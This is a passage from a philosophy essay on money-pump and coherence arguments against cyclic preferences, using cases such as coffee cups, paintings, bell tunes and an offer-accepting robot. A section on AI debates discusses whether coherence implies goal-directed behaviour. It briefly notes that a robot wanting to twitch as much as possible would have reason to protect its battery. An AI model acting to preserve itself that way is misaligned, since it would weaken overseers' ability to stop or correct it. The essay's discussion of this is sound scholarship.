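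Chance is also a convenient currency when a pump needs to worsen each option by different amounts. *Exploiting Cyclic Preference* (Ahmed 2016) defends self-regulating agents, who avoid any step that could lead to a result they would reject in a direct choice among everything available at the start. The coffee drinker would reject A-minus in such a choice, so she would turn down the first offer and keep her coin. Gustafsson answers that the backward-induction argument for accepting still applies to her, but he also designs a pump for such agents that requires two sourings of each option, six in all. With Omar, a dealer could try to use a 1% and a 2% risk of a bare wall as the two sourings of each painting.

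It is less clear that the draw counts as exploitation by Gustafsson's own definition. A souring must be certain to be worse in some respect, but 99 times out of 100 Omar ends up exactly as he began. The draw also isn't a gamble between A and a souring of A, unless a bare wall counts as an inferior version of painting A. In *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, Elga and Gustafsson (2026) argue that people who treat bets with known odds differently from bets with unknown odds are open to money pumps. They describe the victims as people who "give up, for no gain, what they could have kept for free". This description fits Omar's case better, because he gives up part of his chance of having A and gains nothing by it.

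### Can every agent pay in this currency?

Some agents would refuse the draw. Omar's lists do not mention gambles, so his circle does not determine whether he would take any risk of a bare wall. He might think a bare wall is so bad that no better painting is worth any risk of it. If so, he would turn down the draw and take B.

A trader could answer that everyone takes such risks. People cross a road to get a better cup of coffee, despite a tiny risk of death. That is good evidence about people, but a premise about every rational agent needs more support. The obvious support is Continuity, one of the four axioms behind Expected Utility Theory. Roughly, it requires that if someone prefers X to Y and Y to Z, a small enough risk of Z does not make X worse than Y.

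Gustafsson does not assume Continuity in his argument against cycles, and he distinguishes it from the unidimensional premise, which does not concern probabilities. His defence of Continuity relies on all the other axioms, including transitivity. Using that defence against Omar, whose preferences are not transitive, would therefore assume that they ought to be.

The dealer could avoid the problem by replacing the bare wall with B, so that the gamble gives A with a probability of 99% and B with a probability of 1%. This gamble never turns out worse than B and usually turns out better, so anyone who prefers A to B has a reason to prefer the gamble to B, regardless of how bad they think a bare wall is. By the same reasoning, A for certain is better than the gamble. Every agent with this circle prefers A to B, so the dealer would have a currency for all of them, as long as they judge gambles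 in this way.

But it is a doubtful currency. If the black ball comes up, the dealer has to hand over B to get A, so he has made an exchange rather than got something for nothing. Gustafsson makes the same complaint about Cantwell's scheme. It is also less clear that Omar has lost anything. He prefers A to B, but he would also have welcomed swapping A for C and then C for B. A bare wall would be a clearer loss, because he prefers every painting to it and so no series of swaps he welcomes would lead there.

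The trader therefore has to choose between a clear loss that some agents will refuse to risk and a disputable loss that they should all be willing to risk. The premise that some loss in between will always work is true of nearly everyone, but I think it is an assumption about what agents happen to want, not a requirement of rationality. Petra and the admissions officer don't seem confused, though both violate Unidimensional Continuity.

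A defender of Gustafsson could try to do without such a currency. Omar's circle has the same structure as the coffee drinker's. If hers is irrational, it would be odd for his to be rational merely because he cares about fewer things. The ban on rational luck applies a similar idea to situations, since it counts preferences as irrational in every situation if they would force an agent into irrationality in one. The defender could extend the ban to agents, so that a circle which is irrational in one agent is irrational in all of them.

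Extending the ban in this way assumes that the circle alone causes the coffee drinker's loss. She pays because she has the circle, but her payment is a loss because she also wants to keep the coin. Omar has the circle but no such wish. Whether that difference matters is the point in dispute, so her case alone doesn't justify extending the ban to him.

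## What if the agent's goals concern what it does, not what it has?

Omar cares about very little, but he does care about a result, which is the painting that ends up on the wall. Other agents have action-directed goals, which concern what they do or how they do it. Someone who walks a circular route every Sunday wants to do the walk, so a lift home would not meet her goal, even though the walk also ends at her front door. A money pump argument compares what an agent ends up with to what it could have kept, and it is unclear whether that comparison means anything for an agent with an action-directed goal.

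The answer depends on why the agent trades. It may value the swapping itself, have cyclic preferences among actions, or follow a rule without ranking anything.

### A robot that wants to accept offers

A robot could have the sole aim of accepting as many offers as it can. Say it holds a dollar and the cup with one lump of sugar (A). A trader offers it three lumps (C) for A, then two lumps (B) for C, and then A for B plus $1. The robot accepts all three offers. It now has the cup it started with and no dollar, but by its own standard it has done perfectly.

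The agent's holdings have gone in a circle, but its preferences are complete and transitive. It prefers three acceptances to two, two to one and one to none, and it is indifferent between histories with the same number. If it also ranks gambles by the average number of acceptances, it conforms to Expected Utility Theory. An onlooker who recorded only the cups might think the agent had the coffee drinker's preferences, although it ignored the cups when choosing.

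The robot also has not paid for something it could have kept for free. It cares only about accepting offers, so A without the dollar after three acceptances is better by its standards than A with the dollar after none, and is therefore not a souring of it. The dollar is like the price of a merry-go-round ride, which people pay for the ride even though it takes them back to where they got on.

In the Upfront Money Pump, whether the robot has to pay depends on exactly what it aims to do. Trading ends as soon as it accepts an offer, so it can accept only one. A-minus, B and C each give it one acceptance, so it doesn't have to choose A-minus, which costs a dollar. A robot that wanted to accept the largest possible share of its offers would have to pay, because accepting at once gives it one out of one and waiting gives it at best one out of two. Even then, the dollar would not be something it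 wanted to keep.

People also pay to end up where they started. Suppose a man likes to wear a red shirt on weekdays and a green one at weekends, and a shop charges him $1 to exchange them every Saturday and every Monday. He spends $104 a year and keeps getting the red shirt back. His preferences do not conflict, because they apply to different days. He seems to prefer each shirt to the other only if one leaves out the days. AI Impacts gives the example of an airline that boasts of having money-pumped its passenger, who isn't worried because she wanted the journey.

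However, adding dates does not remove every circle. Suppose that for next Monday the man prefers a red shirt to a green one, green to yellow, and yellow to red. If he holds a ticket for the red shirt, a trader can run the Upfront Money Pump on him with tickets, and he will give up a dollar that he wanted to keep.

### A circle among actions

The same can happen with actions. Ines plays the bells in a town's clock tower at noon. She cares which tune she plays and about nothing that results from it. If a colleague played the tune instead, that would be worth nothing to her.

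She ranks three tunes, *a*, *b* and *c*, by difficulty, loudness and age, and she prefers one tune to another if it ranks higher on at least two of these. (Gustafsson credits a case of this form to a 1954 paper by May.) The order is *a*, *b*, *c* by difficulty, *b*, *c*, *a* by loudness, and *c*, *a*, *b* by age. So she prefers *a* to *b*, *b* to *c*, and *c* to *a*.

Nobody can exchange a performance that has already happened, so a trader has to deal in future ones. Suppose the owner of the tower unlocks the bells for only one tune at a time and issues slips that determine which one. A slip for *a* entitles Ines to play *a*, and nothing else, at noon on each of the next hundred days. She may exchange her slip until the first noon.

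She holds a slip for *a*. She would not mind losing money, so the owner tries to make her give up a performance instead. He first offers her a slip for 99 days of *a* and silence on the hundredth. If she refuses, he offers her a hundred days of *b*, and if she refuses again, a hundred days of *c*. The dealing ends when she accepts an offer.

Like the coffee drinker, she can see that refusing the first offer would lead her to *b*, so she is choosing between playing *a* 99 times and *b* a hundred times. If the tune matters more to her than one missed noon in a hundred, she accepts the shorter slip. She gives up a performance that she wanted and could have kept by refusing three times. All four conditions of the Principle of Unexploitability hold, though she does not care about any object or sum of money.

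The owner needs several things to be true of her. Her preferences for a single noon have to carry over to a hundred noons, but they may not, since someone who would rather play *a* than *b* today might dread playing *a* every day until winter. She also has to be willing to give up some performance for the tune she prefers, which is the premise about sourings again.

When preferences concern actions, the pump also requires Ines to regard playing *a* because a slip allows nothing else as the same as playing *a* because she feels like it. Many people care about acting spontaneously and would deny that these are the same. If Ines denies it, the owner's slips don't give her any of the performances she was comparing. He could try making his offers in the last minute before noon, but that won't work either if she dislikes any arrangement in which someone else limits what she may play. Her preferences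 would still be cyclic, but nobody could pump her.

### Following a rule without ranking anything

A device could be programmed to accept every offer it receives, without counting its acceptances or comparing one result with another. If it received the same three offers as the robot, it would make the same trades and also lose a dollar.

Gustafsson takes a preference to be a disposition to have "a psychologically real mental ranking" of the options if one were to compare them. The device has no such disposition, so on this account it has no preferences. Money-pump arguments are criticisms of patterns of preference, so they don't apply to the device. Its owner may have good reason to replace it, but that is because the owner wants the dollar.

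People can follow rules in this way too. Someone with a strict rule against lying may refuse to tell one lie today even if it would save her from telling five tomorrow. If her goal were to tell as few lies as possible, she would tell the lie. One could instead say that her preferences change, so that today she cares most about being honest today, and tomorrow about being honest tomorrow. But Gustafsson's pumps would not apply to her on that description either, because he assumes the agent's preferences stay the same throughout the series of offers.

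An observer who sees only three accepted offers cannot tell whether an agent wants the cups, wants to accept offers, or follows a rule. Seeing how the agent responds to other offers would help.

| Agent | Offered an identical cup for its own | Offered one swap now, or two later if it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted coffee drinker | May do either | Accepts if she prefers the new cup |
| Robot that wants as many acceptances as possible | Accepts | Refuses, then accepts the other two |
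| Device that accepts every offer | Accepts | Accepts at once |

Tests like these work only if we decide beforehand what counts as the same option. Otherwise, any surprising answer could be due to the time of day or to what happened earlier.

### How finely may one describe an outcome?

The robot escapes criticism because "A after three acceptances" and "A after none" are different outcomes for it. The coffee drinker could try the same defence. Schick pointed out that she might prefer A-minus to B and still prefer B to the more specific outcome of getting A-minus when she could have kept A. In that case, she would turn down the trader's first offer and keep her coin.

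Gustafsson replies that if people may describe outcomes as finely as they like, any series of choices is compatible with rationality. Suppose a customer exchanges A for C on Monday, C for B on Tuesday, and B for A on Wednesday. She can say that she preferred C-on-Monday to A-on-Monday, B-on-Tuesday to C-on-Tuesday, and A-on-Wednesday to B-on-Wednesday. None of these options appears twice, so her preferences do not form a cycle. She could defend any other series of choices in the same way, so the ban on cyclic preferences would not rule out any choices.

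To prevent this, he adopts the Principle of Individuation by Rational Indifference. Under this principle, two final outcomes are the same if and only if rationality requires an agent to be indifferent between them. The customer may count the day as part of the outcome only if rationality allows her to care about it. The man with the shirts presumably passes this test, since it isn't irrational to dress differently at weekends.

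Broome had proposed a similar principle, which distinguishes two outcomes if and only if rationality permits a preference between them. The two principles disagree about outcomes, if there are any, that are so unlike each other that rationality requires a preferential gap between them. Broome's principle would count such outcomes as the same, because rationality permits no preference between them, while Gustafsson's counts them as different, because rationality does not require indifference.

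Gustafsson also considers whether his principle contradicts itself in the coffee example. If someone can't taste the difference between one lump and two, or between two and three, rationality arguably requires indifference within each pair. The principle would then make one lump the same outcome as two, and two the same as three, while one and three remained different. He answers that the person can tell the cups apart indirectly. One lump tastes noticeably different from three, but two lumps do not, so comparing each cup with the three-lump cup reveals a difference between them.

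Under the principle, whether the offer-accepting robot's preferences are cyclic depends on whether a rational agent may care about accepting offers. If it may, the robot's histories are different outcomes and there is no cycle. If it may not, the robot is irrational for having that aim, whatever trades it makes. Either way, the lost dollar doesn't affect whether the robot is rational, so a money pump cannot show that it is irrational. A critic would need a separate argument that no rational agent could have its aim.

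### Preferences that no choice could test

Broome's traveller, who would go mountaineering rather than stay at home like a coward, also cares about how he acts.

Gustafsson calls preferences practical if, for each pair of options they compare, someone could face a choice between the two. The traveller's preference for the mountains over "home when Rome is the only alternative" is not practical, so no observer could see him act on it.

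Gustafsson's reply to this case relies on the individuation principle, which lets him count "home when Rome is the only alternative" and "home without being a coward" as the same outcome. The traveller could face a choice between "home without being a coward" and the mountains if, for instance, he had a sick child to look after, because staying home would then not be cowardly.

This works because one can separate cowardice from the list of alternatives. The separation is harder with other action-directed goals. A trader cannot offer the robot "A with no offers accepted", because taking it would mean accepting an offer. Somebody could get around this by leaving two doors open, one of which leads to a room where nobody makes offers, as long as walking through a door doesn't count as accepting an offer. If Ines values spontaneity, there may be no way around the problem for her, because a slip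 that guaranteed her a spontaneous performance of *a* would stop the performance from being spontaneous.

Gustafsson acknowledges that a critic may deny his pumps are possible if some outcomes "cannot occur in the relevant sequential patterns". His other example comes from population ethics. Many people prefer a large population with excellent lives (A) to a larger one in which everyone's life is barely worth living (Z). They prefer Z to A-plus, which consists of the people in A, just as well off as they are in A, and many extra people whose lives are slightly worse than those in Z. And they prefer A-plus to A, because the extra people's lives are worth living and nobody is worse off.

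These preferences are cyclic. But Z and A-plus contain the same people, and on one view of personal identity, nobody could have come into existence through a different chain of causes. Since each route through the pump would bring the extra people into existence differently, no series of offers could include the outcomes required for the pump. Gustafsson rejects this view because he thinks the beginning and end of a life should be treated alike, and he finds it implausible that each person could have died only in the way they actually will.

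His reply may succeed for populations, but it does not fully cover agents like Ines. A person can compare two options in her mind even if nobody could ever offer her both. By his own account of preference, that comparison is enough for a real preference, so a real cycle can include preferences that no one could test. The ban on rational luck does not help, since it covers only possible situations.

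### Is it irrational to care about how one acts?

Gustafsson could close part of this gap by arguing that it is irrational for agents to care about how they act. He does argue this about two such concerns: keeping to a plan for its own sake and avoiding being money-pumped for its own sake.

In the simple pump, an agent that has swapped A for C and C for B is finally offered a choice between keeping B and paying to get A back, which would leave it with A-minus. Suppose it prefers A-minus to B but refuses because accepting would mean being pumped. Gustafsson asks why it should still care about that, since it can no longer have A for free. The missed opportunity is a sunk cost, like the price of a ticket to a film that turns out to be dull.

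The Upfront Money Pump is harder for him, because the agent hasn't yet lost A when the trader asks for the coin. His answer uses backward induction. Once the agent has refused the first offer, nobody can pump it any more, so a wish not to be pumped has no effect on its later choices. It would then choose B as before, so it knows from the start that it will not keep A for free. Since the agent will lose A whatever it does, it should already treat that loss as a sunk cost and choose between A-minus and B on their merits.

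He can still hold that being pumped is a sign of irrationality, since he thinks paying for something one can no longer have for free is not necessarily irrational.

The claim that no rational agent cares about its actions for their own sake would be much stronger, and Gustafsson's treatment of another case suggests that he would not accept it. In this example, from the economist Mark Machina, a mother has one indivisible treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She does not mind which of them gets it, but she prefers tossing a coin to choosing one herself. Abigail wins the toss, and the mother now prefers to give her the treat, even though she was indifferent before the toss.

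Machina used the example to argue that a rational person may take account of options that are no longer open. Gustafsson explains the mother's preference by saying that she cares about fairness, and that Abigail getting the treat fairly is a different outcome from her getting it unfairly. So he allows that, if the mother's preference is rational, how something comes about can be part of the outcome.

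The concern he rejects, unlike the mother's, seems to count the same loss twice. Being pumped is bad because the agent loses the coin, and this agent has already counted the coin when it objects to being pumped as well. But the mother cares about fairness in addition to who gets the treat, and Ines cares about playing although she wants no result from it, so neither of them counts anything twice. Gustafsson's argument about sunk costs doesn't apply to them either, because Ines is not trying to make up for a missed opportunity when she plays her tune.

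So the argument does not extend to action-directed goals in general. If it did, dancing, Sunday walks and most games would be irrational. It is more plausible against people who claim to care about their actions only when they need to defend their choices. If the coffee drinker says that she enjoys swapping cups, we can ask whether she would pay to exchange her cup for an identical one. If she would not, the enjoyment does not explain her trades.

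### The twitching robot

In debates about artificial intelligence, the triviality worry has become an objection to coherence arguments, which include money pumps. According to these arguments, an agent that departs from Expected Utility Theory must be following a dominated strategy. Yudkowsky had argued that sufficiently optimized agents would therefore appear coherent. Rohin Shah replied in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018) that one can describe any agent as maximizing expected utility.

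His construction starts from the agent's policy, a complete list of what it would do after every possible history. For any history *h* and action *a*, let the utility *U*(*h*, *a*) be 1 if the policy would take *a* after *h*, and 0 otherwise. The agent then scores 1 at every step, and an agent that acted differently would score less. The device that accepts every offer scores three points for its three trades. But a device that accepted the first offer, refused the second and accepted the third would also score three points, because we write each device's function only after finding out what the device does.

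(The formula needs care if the number of steps can vary. Suppose that only offers count as steps, and that refusing one offer brings two more. The device could then score two by breaking its pattern once and only one by keeping to it. The simplest remedy is to award nothing for any step after a departure.)

Shah asks whether this makes Expected Utility Theory empty. Most of its axioms concern probabilities, and in a world without chance the axioms require only that preferences over outcomes be transitive. When an agent chooses one whole history over the others, an observer can always attribute transitive preferences to it by ranking the chosen history above the rest.

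His best-known example is a robot that just twitches. AI Impacts describes several preferences one could attribute to it. The robot might want to make the right twitch in each situation, want exactly this history of the world, twitches included, or be indifferent between all outcomes. None of these is a preference for twitching as much as possible, which would give the robot a reason to protect its battery.

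On Gustafsson's account of preference, a robot whose motors run on random numbers has none of these preferences, because it has no disposition to rank anything. With Shah's formula, one can describe the robot's behaviour without contradiction by treating a rule-follower as an agent with a very detailed action-directed goal. That is enough for Shah's purpose, which is only to show that coherence does not imply a dangerous kind of goal. The formula doesn't establish what the agent wants, or whether it wants anything.

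In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), Richard Ngo concluded that Shah was broadly correct but that the issue was more complex than Shah had suggested. Ngo later added a note saying that he still stood by the thrust of the essay but was no longer confident that its two definitions were useful.

Ronny Fernandez, in *comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed*, accepts that one can model anything as maximizing utility, but argues that when it is a good idea to do so, the agent's behaviour will seem goal-directed, at least to whoever is using the model. The examples above fit this well. "It wants to accept as many offers as possible" is a short description that predicts how the robot would respond to offers nobody has made yet. For the twitching robot, one would have to list all the twitches first, and the utility function would predict nothing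 beyond that list.

AI Impacts objects to the standard of proof. Coherence arguments may make goal-directed behaviour more probable even if they do not logically imply it, and changes in probability are what matter to someone worried about how AI systems will turn out.

Another response is to restrict what the preferences may be about. If an agent cares only about the state of the world at some future time, such as which cup it holds at midnight, it cannot defend a series of swaps by saying that it valued the swaps themselves. If its preferences among midnight cups were cyclic, the cycle would be real, and a trader could run the money pump by trading vouchers for cups to be delivered at midnight. This avoids the triviality worry without any claim about what is rational to want. But it applies only to agents that care only about results, so it leaves out Ines, the mother with the coin and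 the offer-accepting robot. Anyone using it against a particular agent must first show that the agent has preferences of this kind, and a record of its trades is not enough to show that.

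## Are cyclic preferences faulty even when nothing can be drained?

Nora, Omar and Ines all have cyclic preferences, but a trader might get nothing out of any of them. Nora does not mind losing dollars, Omar may refuse to risk a bare wall, and Ines may value a spontaneity that no slip of paper can guarantee. In his 2013 paper, Gustafsson argued that such preferences are irrational anyway, because a person who has them cannot make even one good choice. This direct argument involves no payment or series of trades.

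### Three cups on a counter

Suppose a café offers Nora three cups of coffee, and she has to take one. Cup A has one lump of sugar, B has two and C has three. She prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Whichever cup she takes, she prefers another that she could have had, since she prefers C if she takes A, A if she takes B, and B if she takes C.

Gustafsson turns this into a criticism by relying on what Piper, in *The Money Pump Is Necessarily Diachronic*, calls the non-dominated choice principle. Under this principle, a rational agent never chooses an option when it prefers another available one. Nora cannot satisfy the principle when all three cups are on the counter. Given the ban on rational luck, her cyclic preferences are therefore irrational.

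In a note to his 2022 book, Gustafsson credits the argument to the economist Gordon Tullock's 1964 paper *The Irrationality of Intransitivity*. He also thinks that Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes had the same point in mind in 1955. On his reading, they told the story of the bribes only to illustrate that Mr. S. would regret whichever job he took, and it isn't clear that they meant to show him paying for something he could have kept for free.

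Two people can look alike in a money pump even though the direct argument applies to only one of them. Nora and Paul are both indifferent to money, and both may hand over a dollar for nothing. But Paul's preferences are well-ordered, so he takes A from the counter and would not rather have either of the other cups, while Nora would prefer another cup whichever one she took. Omar is in Nora's position. He prefers whatever a majority of the club's three members prefers, and whichever painting he hangs, there is another that two of them prefer. Ines will also play one tune while preferring another if the owner of the clock tower unlocks the bells for all three. The argument applies to Nora, Omar and Ines even if they don't mind losing anything.

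If the argument succeeds, losing the coin in the money pump only illustrates a fault that cyclic preferences already have. Gustafsson could then hold both that freely losing money need not be irrational and that Nora is irrational. He could also ignore foresight and firm resolutions, the usual ways of escaping a pump, because Nora has no later choice to predict or plan for when she is at the counter.

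The argument still doesn't apply to some cyclic preferences. Broome's traveller may prefer the mountains to "home when Rome is the only alternative", but no menu can contain both of those options, so nobody can offer him every option in his cycle at once. Gustafsson would first have to redescribe the options, as with the money pump.

### Can a single choice reveal a circle?

Piper denies that a single choice can involve cyclic preferences. In her view, when Mr. S. picks one of three jobs, he picks the one he most prefers. He may rank the jobs from best to worst, prefer one and be indifferent between the other two, or be indifferent among all three, and none of these rankings is cyclic. Anyone who says he prefers another job to the one he picked must be relying on choices he made at other times, so the argument involves a series of choices after all. She concludes that two familiar answers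 to the money pump are still relevant. Schick's answer is to look back, notice the inconsistent pattern in one's choices, and stop. McClennen's is to resolve, when choosing, to abide by the choice later.

This objection assumes the theory of revealed preference, the theory that people's choices reveal what they prefer. Piper acknowledges this, and in a note she even suggests that the difficulty of revealing two inconsistent preferences in one act is a reason to reject the theory. But she asks those who reject it to give another account of preference and use it to explain how Mr. S. could choose one job while most preferring another that he has never chosen.

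Block and Barnett, in *Transitivity and the Money Pump*, question whether even a series of choices reveals cyclic preferences. They consider someone who chooses A over B, later B over C, and later still C over A. They write that Austrian economists react to this with a "so what", because three events at three different times need not be related. If a single choice cannot reveal a cycle, and a series of three does not have to be evidence of one, then choices alone never prove that anyone has cyclic preferences.

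That is a good reason not to identify preferences with choices, and Gustafsson does not, since he discusses preferences between options that nobody could ever choose between. If a preference is instead a disposition to favour one option over another when comparing them, a person can have several preferences at once, just as someone can know both French and German without speaking them at the same time. So Nora can have all three of her preferences before she chooses anything at the counter.

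She could even reveal her cyclic preferences in a single act. Suppose the café asks her to fill in an order form before it knows which cups it will have. She writes that if it has only A and B she wants A, if it has only B and C she wants B, and if it has only A and C she wants C. That one form contains the whole cycle. Piper considers a similar case in a note, where Mr. S. chooses a combination of rankings all at once. She grants that he could violate transitivity this way, but sets the case aside because nobody could then pump him. That reason doesn't apply here, since the direct argument is supposed to work without a pump.

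The form does leave something out. Nora has not written what the café should bring her if it has all three cups.

### Do preferences between pairs settle a choice among three?

Levy argues that this omission undermines the direct argument. In 2013 Gustafsson had discussed the economist Kenneth Arrow's restriction of preference to choices between two options. Under that restriction, we may not know what Mr. S. would do when he faces three. Gustafsson answered that we don't need to know, because we can stipulate that Mr. S. has to choose something, and whatever he chooses, he prefers another option to it. Levy replies that the stipulation guarantees that Mr. S. will choose, but not that he will choose badly. Gustafsson judges the choice bad by Mr. S.'s preferences between pairs of options, and Levy doubts that those preferences carry over to a choice among three.

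Cyclic preferences may not be faulty, as Broome's example of a traveller named Maurice illustrates. When he has only two options, Maurice prefers Rome to the mountains, home to Rome, and the mountains to home. When he has all three, he can choose Rome without regret, because staying home would be cowardly when he could go to the mountains, and Rome seems cultured.

Maurice violates a condition that the economist Amartya Sen called Property α. It requires that someone who would choose an option from a large set would also choose it from any smaller set that still contains it, just as the fastest runner in a school is also the fastest in her class. Suppose Maurice has chosen Rome over both the mountains and home, and then hears that the mountain railway has closed. With only Rome and home left, he stays at home, although he had already turned the mountains down.

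Nobody with cyclic preferences can satisfy Property α if they choose between pairs as they prefer. If Nora takes A from the counter, the property requires her to take A when only A and C are available, but she would take C. If she takes B, it requires her to take B over A, but she would take A. If she takes C, it requires her to take C over B, but she would take B. So the direct argument would succeed if rationality required everyone to obey Property α, but Levy takes Maurice to show that it does not.

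One could reply that Maurice's preferences were never cyclic, because a cowardly stay at home is a different outcome from an ordinary one. Levy anticipates this reply and agrees with Broome that such redescription must have a limit. He therefore considers someone who has to treat "C instead of A" and "C instead of B" as equivalent, because they differ only in which option the person turned down. This person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, so their preferences are cyclic. But Levy holds that they may still regard "C instead of A or B" differently, and so may choose A from the three without preferring C to it in that choice.

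This is hard to accept in the case of the coffee. If Nora doesn't care whether she turned down A or B to get the three-lump cup, it is unclear why she should care that she turned down both, since the coffee is just as sweet. Gustafsson's Principle of Individuation by Rational Indifference strengthens the objection. If having all three cups on the counter introduces something a rational person may care about, as the mountains introduce cowardice, then her options have changed, and her old preferences don't form a circle among the new ones. If it doesn't, the three-lump cup is the same outcome as before, and she still prefers it to A.

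If a café worker removes cup B as Nora reaches for A, Nora will want C instead, even though she was not going to drink B. Maurice can explain why he goes home when the railway closes, but Nora has no similar explanation for why losing cup B changes her choice.

Levy could still object, however, if the cup stayed the same. He could say that a preference between two options is a reason to choose one over the other when they are the only two, and that choosing among three on the basis of several such reasons takes a further rule. Omar's club shows why one might think so. A majority of members prefers C to A, but majorities also prefer A to B and B to C. It would be strange for Omar to conclude from the vote between C and A alone that hanging A is a mistake. A fair-minded chairman might reasonably think that the case for hanging each painting is equally good.

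Levy also suggests that Mr. S. might choose at random, and the idea has some merit. Suppose Nora draws lots, with an equal chance of each cup. Compared with simply taking A, the draw gives her a cup she prefers (C) one time in three, a cup she likes less (B) one time in three, and A itself the rest of the time. The same holds for B and C. So she may not prefer any of the cups to the draw, and if the draw counts as an option, she has an option she would not exchange. But if she draws A and sees that C is still on the counter, she prefers C. The draw only helps if she has to drink whichever cup she draws, and Gustafsson can describe a situation where she cannot draw lots.

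Levy writes that someone can make a satisfactory choice from the three "while remaining irrational", so he is not defending cyclic preferences. He objects that neither version of the money-pump argument has shown what the irrationality consists in.

### A premise that defenders of cycles already reject

Critics also accuse the direct argument of begging the question. Its main premise is that it is irrational to take an option while preferring another that is available. People who think cyclic preferences can be rational presumably already know that, for each option in a cycle, the agent prefers another. They will say that the premise holds only for people who have a favourite. Showing them that Nora violates it only repeats what they already accept about her.

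The premise also implies that some preferences are irrational when nobody would call them so. Suppose someone offers Paul a chance of winning a holiday and lets him set the chance at any level below 100%. Whatever he chooses, he could have chosen a higher chance that he prefers, such as 99.9% instead of 99%. The non-dominated choice principle therefore implies that he must choose irrationally, and the ban on rational luck then implies that his preference for a higher chance of a holiday is irrational in every situation, which is absurd. Gustafsson himself rejects a broad rule against soured options on similar grounds, and the direct argument has the same defect when a menu has infinitely many options.

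The argument can be repaired by applying the principle only to finite menus. It then rules out all cyclic preferences and no others. Someone with no circle among their strict preferences can start with any option on a finite menu and keep moving to one they prefer. They never return to an option they have left, so they must eventually reach one to which they prefer nothing else on the menu. If someone's strict preferences do contain a circle, a menu of just the options in that circle has no such option.

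But it is not obvious what justifies the repair. Both menus are difficult only for people with certain preferences. Someone who did not want a holiday, for example, could choose happily from Paul's. So it is hard to blame the menu for Paul's difficulty but Nora's preferences for hers. The remaining difference is that Paul's preferences among chances fit into a single ranking and Nora's preferences among cups do not. But that is what it means to have cyclic preferences, so it does not explain why they are irrational.

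The critic can also accept that Nora faces a rational dilemma, a situation in which every option is irrational, and still resist the conclusion. If people can face such dilemmas without having done or wanted anything irrational, then her dilemma doesn't show that her preferences are at fault. The ban on rational luck rules this out for dilemmas that arise from preferences. The ban is plausible for something as demanding as a forced loss, but the holiday example suggests that it is much less plausible when combined with a principle that makes dilemmas easy to construct.

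The money pump argument can start from a less controversial premise, the Principle of Unexploitability. Defenders of cyclic preferences can accept this principle, since it does not forbid taking A when C is available. The coffee drinker violates it because she ends up with A-minus when she could have had A, and those two outcomes are not both in her original cycle. The argument therefore gives defenders of cycles a new reason to worry, but only if they mind the loss, and Nora does not. The more controversial premise does apply to her, but defenders of cycles reject it.

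### How to choose from a circle

Anyone who rejects the non-dominated choice principle needs to explain how a person with cyclic preferences should choose, and Gustafsson's book offers an explanation. He first states the principle as the Maximization Rule, under which an agent may choose an option if and only if it prefers no other available option. Because this rule permits none of the options in a cycle, he turns to Schwartz's Uncovered-Choice Rule, which rules out X if and only if the agent prefers some available Y to X and to everything it likes less than X.

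Applied to the café counter, the rule permits all three cups.

| If Nora takes | She prefers | But she prefers her cup to | Does she prefer the second cup to the third? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | C | B | No, she prefers B to C |
| B | A | C | No, she prefers C to A |
| C | B | A | No, she prefers A to B |

In each row she prefers another cup to the one she takes, but that cup is not better in every comparison. For example, C beats A, but only A beats B.

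The rule does more than excuse cyclic preferences. For someone like Paul, with well-ordered preferences, it gives the same results as the Maximization Rule, because he prefers his favourite cup to everything that he prefers a lesser cup to. It also always permits at least one option in a finite menu. Suppose that Y rules out X and that W rules out Y. Then W is preferred to Y and to everything Y is preferred to, which includes X and everything X is preferred to. So W rules out X. Options therefore cannot rule one another out in a circle, and at least one in a finite menu must survive.

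This seems to contradict what Gustafsson wrote in 2013. If rationality permits Nora to take A while she prefers C, the direct argument fails. The two works are compatible only if he states the Uncovered-Choice Rule for the sake of argument, and the context supports that reading. He introduces the rule to see whether a naive agent, which picks a plan for its result without asking whether it will stick to the plan, could escape the simple pump. In that pump, a trader offers C for A, then B for C, then A-minus for B. Under the rule, the agent may plan to make the first two swaps and end up with B. But by the third offer it can no longer get A, and it prefers A-minus to B, so it swaps again and ends up with something worse than the A it started with.

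So an agent that can choose from a circle of options without being irrational may still be open to exploitation. The Upfront Money Pump makes the point more strongly because the coffee drinker is rationally required to pay. Once she predicts her later choices, each of her decisions in this pump is effectively between two options. The Uncovered-Choice Rule and the Maximization Rule agree in such cases that she must take the one she prefers. Levy's doubt about choices among three options therefore does not apply to this pump, which Gustafsson and Rabinowicz published six years after his paper. To extend his doubt to it, he would have to claim that offers she has already turned down can change her preference between the remaining options, but Decision-Tree Separability does not allow those offers to affect which choice is rational.

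This strengthens the money-pump argument and weakens the idea that the loss is only an illustration. If the Maximization Rule is a requirement of rationality, Nora's choice among the three cups is enough to show that she is irrational, and the trader is unnecessary. If the Uncovered-Choice Rule is correct, that choice doesn't show any fault, and the case against cyclic preferences depends on her losing the coin. In his 2022 note, Gustafsson says only that regretting any choice from the three "may be" a sign of irrationality in itself, and he relies mainly on the pumps.

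### A symptom of what?

Being exploitable may itself be what makes an agent irrational. Nora is then rational as long as she doesn't mind losing what traders ask for. If she begins to care about money on Tuesday, she becomes irrational on Tuesday, though she feels the same about coffee. Alternatively, being exploitable may be a symptom of a fault in the preferences themselves, which is how Levy presents Gustafsson's 2013 view. Nora may then have the fault on Monday too, before she cares about money. But exploitability is a symptom only if there is such a fault, so anyone who holds this view has to say what the fault is.

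Levy compares the money pump with Dutch books, and David Lewis's diagnosis of Dutch books shows what a good answer would look like. Suppose a man thinks there is a 60% chance that it will rain tomorrow and a 60% chance that it won't. He will pay up to 60 cents each for two tickets, one that pays $1 if it rains and one that pays $1 if it stays dry. If he buys both for 60 cents each, he spends $1.20 and is certain to get back $1. Lewis located the fault in the man's having two opinions about the value of the same purchase. The man values the pair at $1.20 when he prices the tickets separately, but he also values it at $1, because it is obviously certain to pay that amount.

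Now suppose the man is indifferent to money. The tickets are worth nothing to him, so he no longer has two opinions about their value and loses nothing he wants. But he is still mistaken about the weather, because exactly one of rain and no rain will happen. The two chances should add up to 100%, and his add up to 120%. In this case a fault remains even when nothing can be drained, and we can identify it without mentioning a bookmaker.

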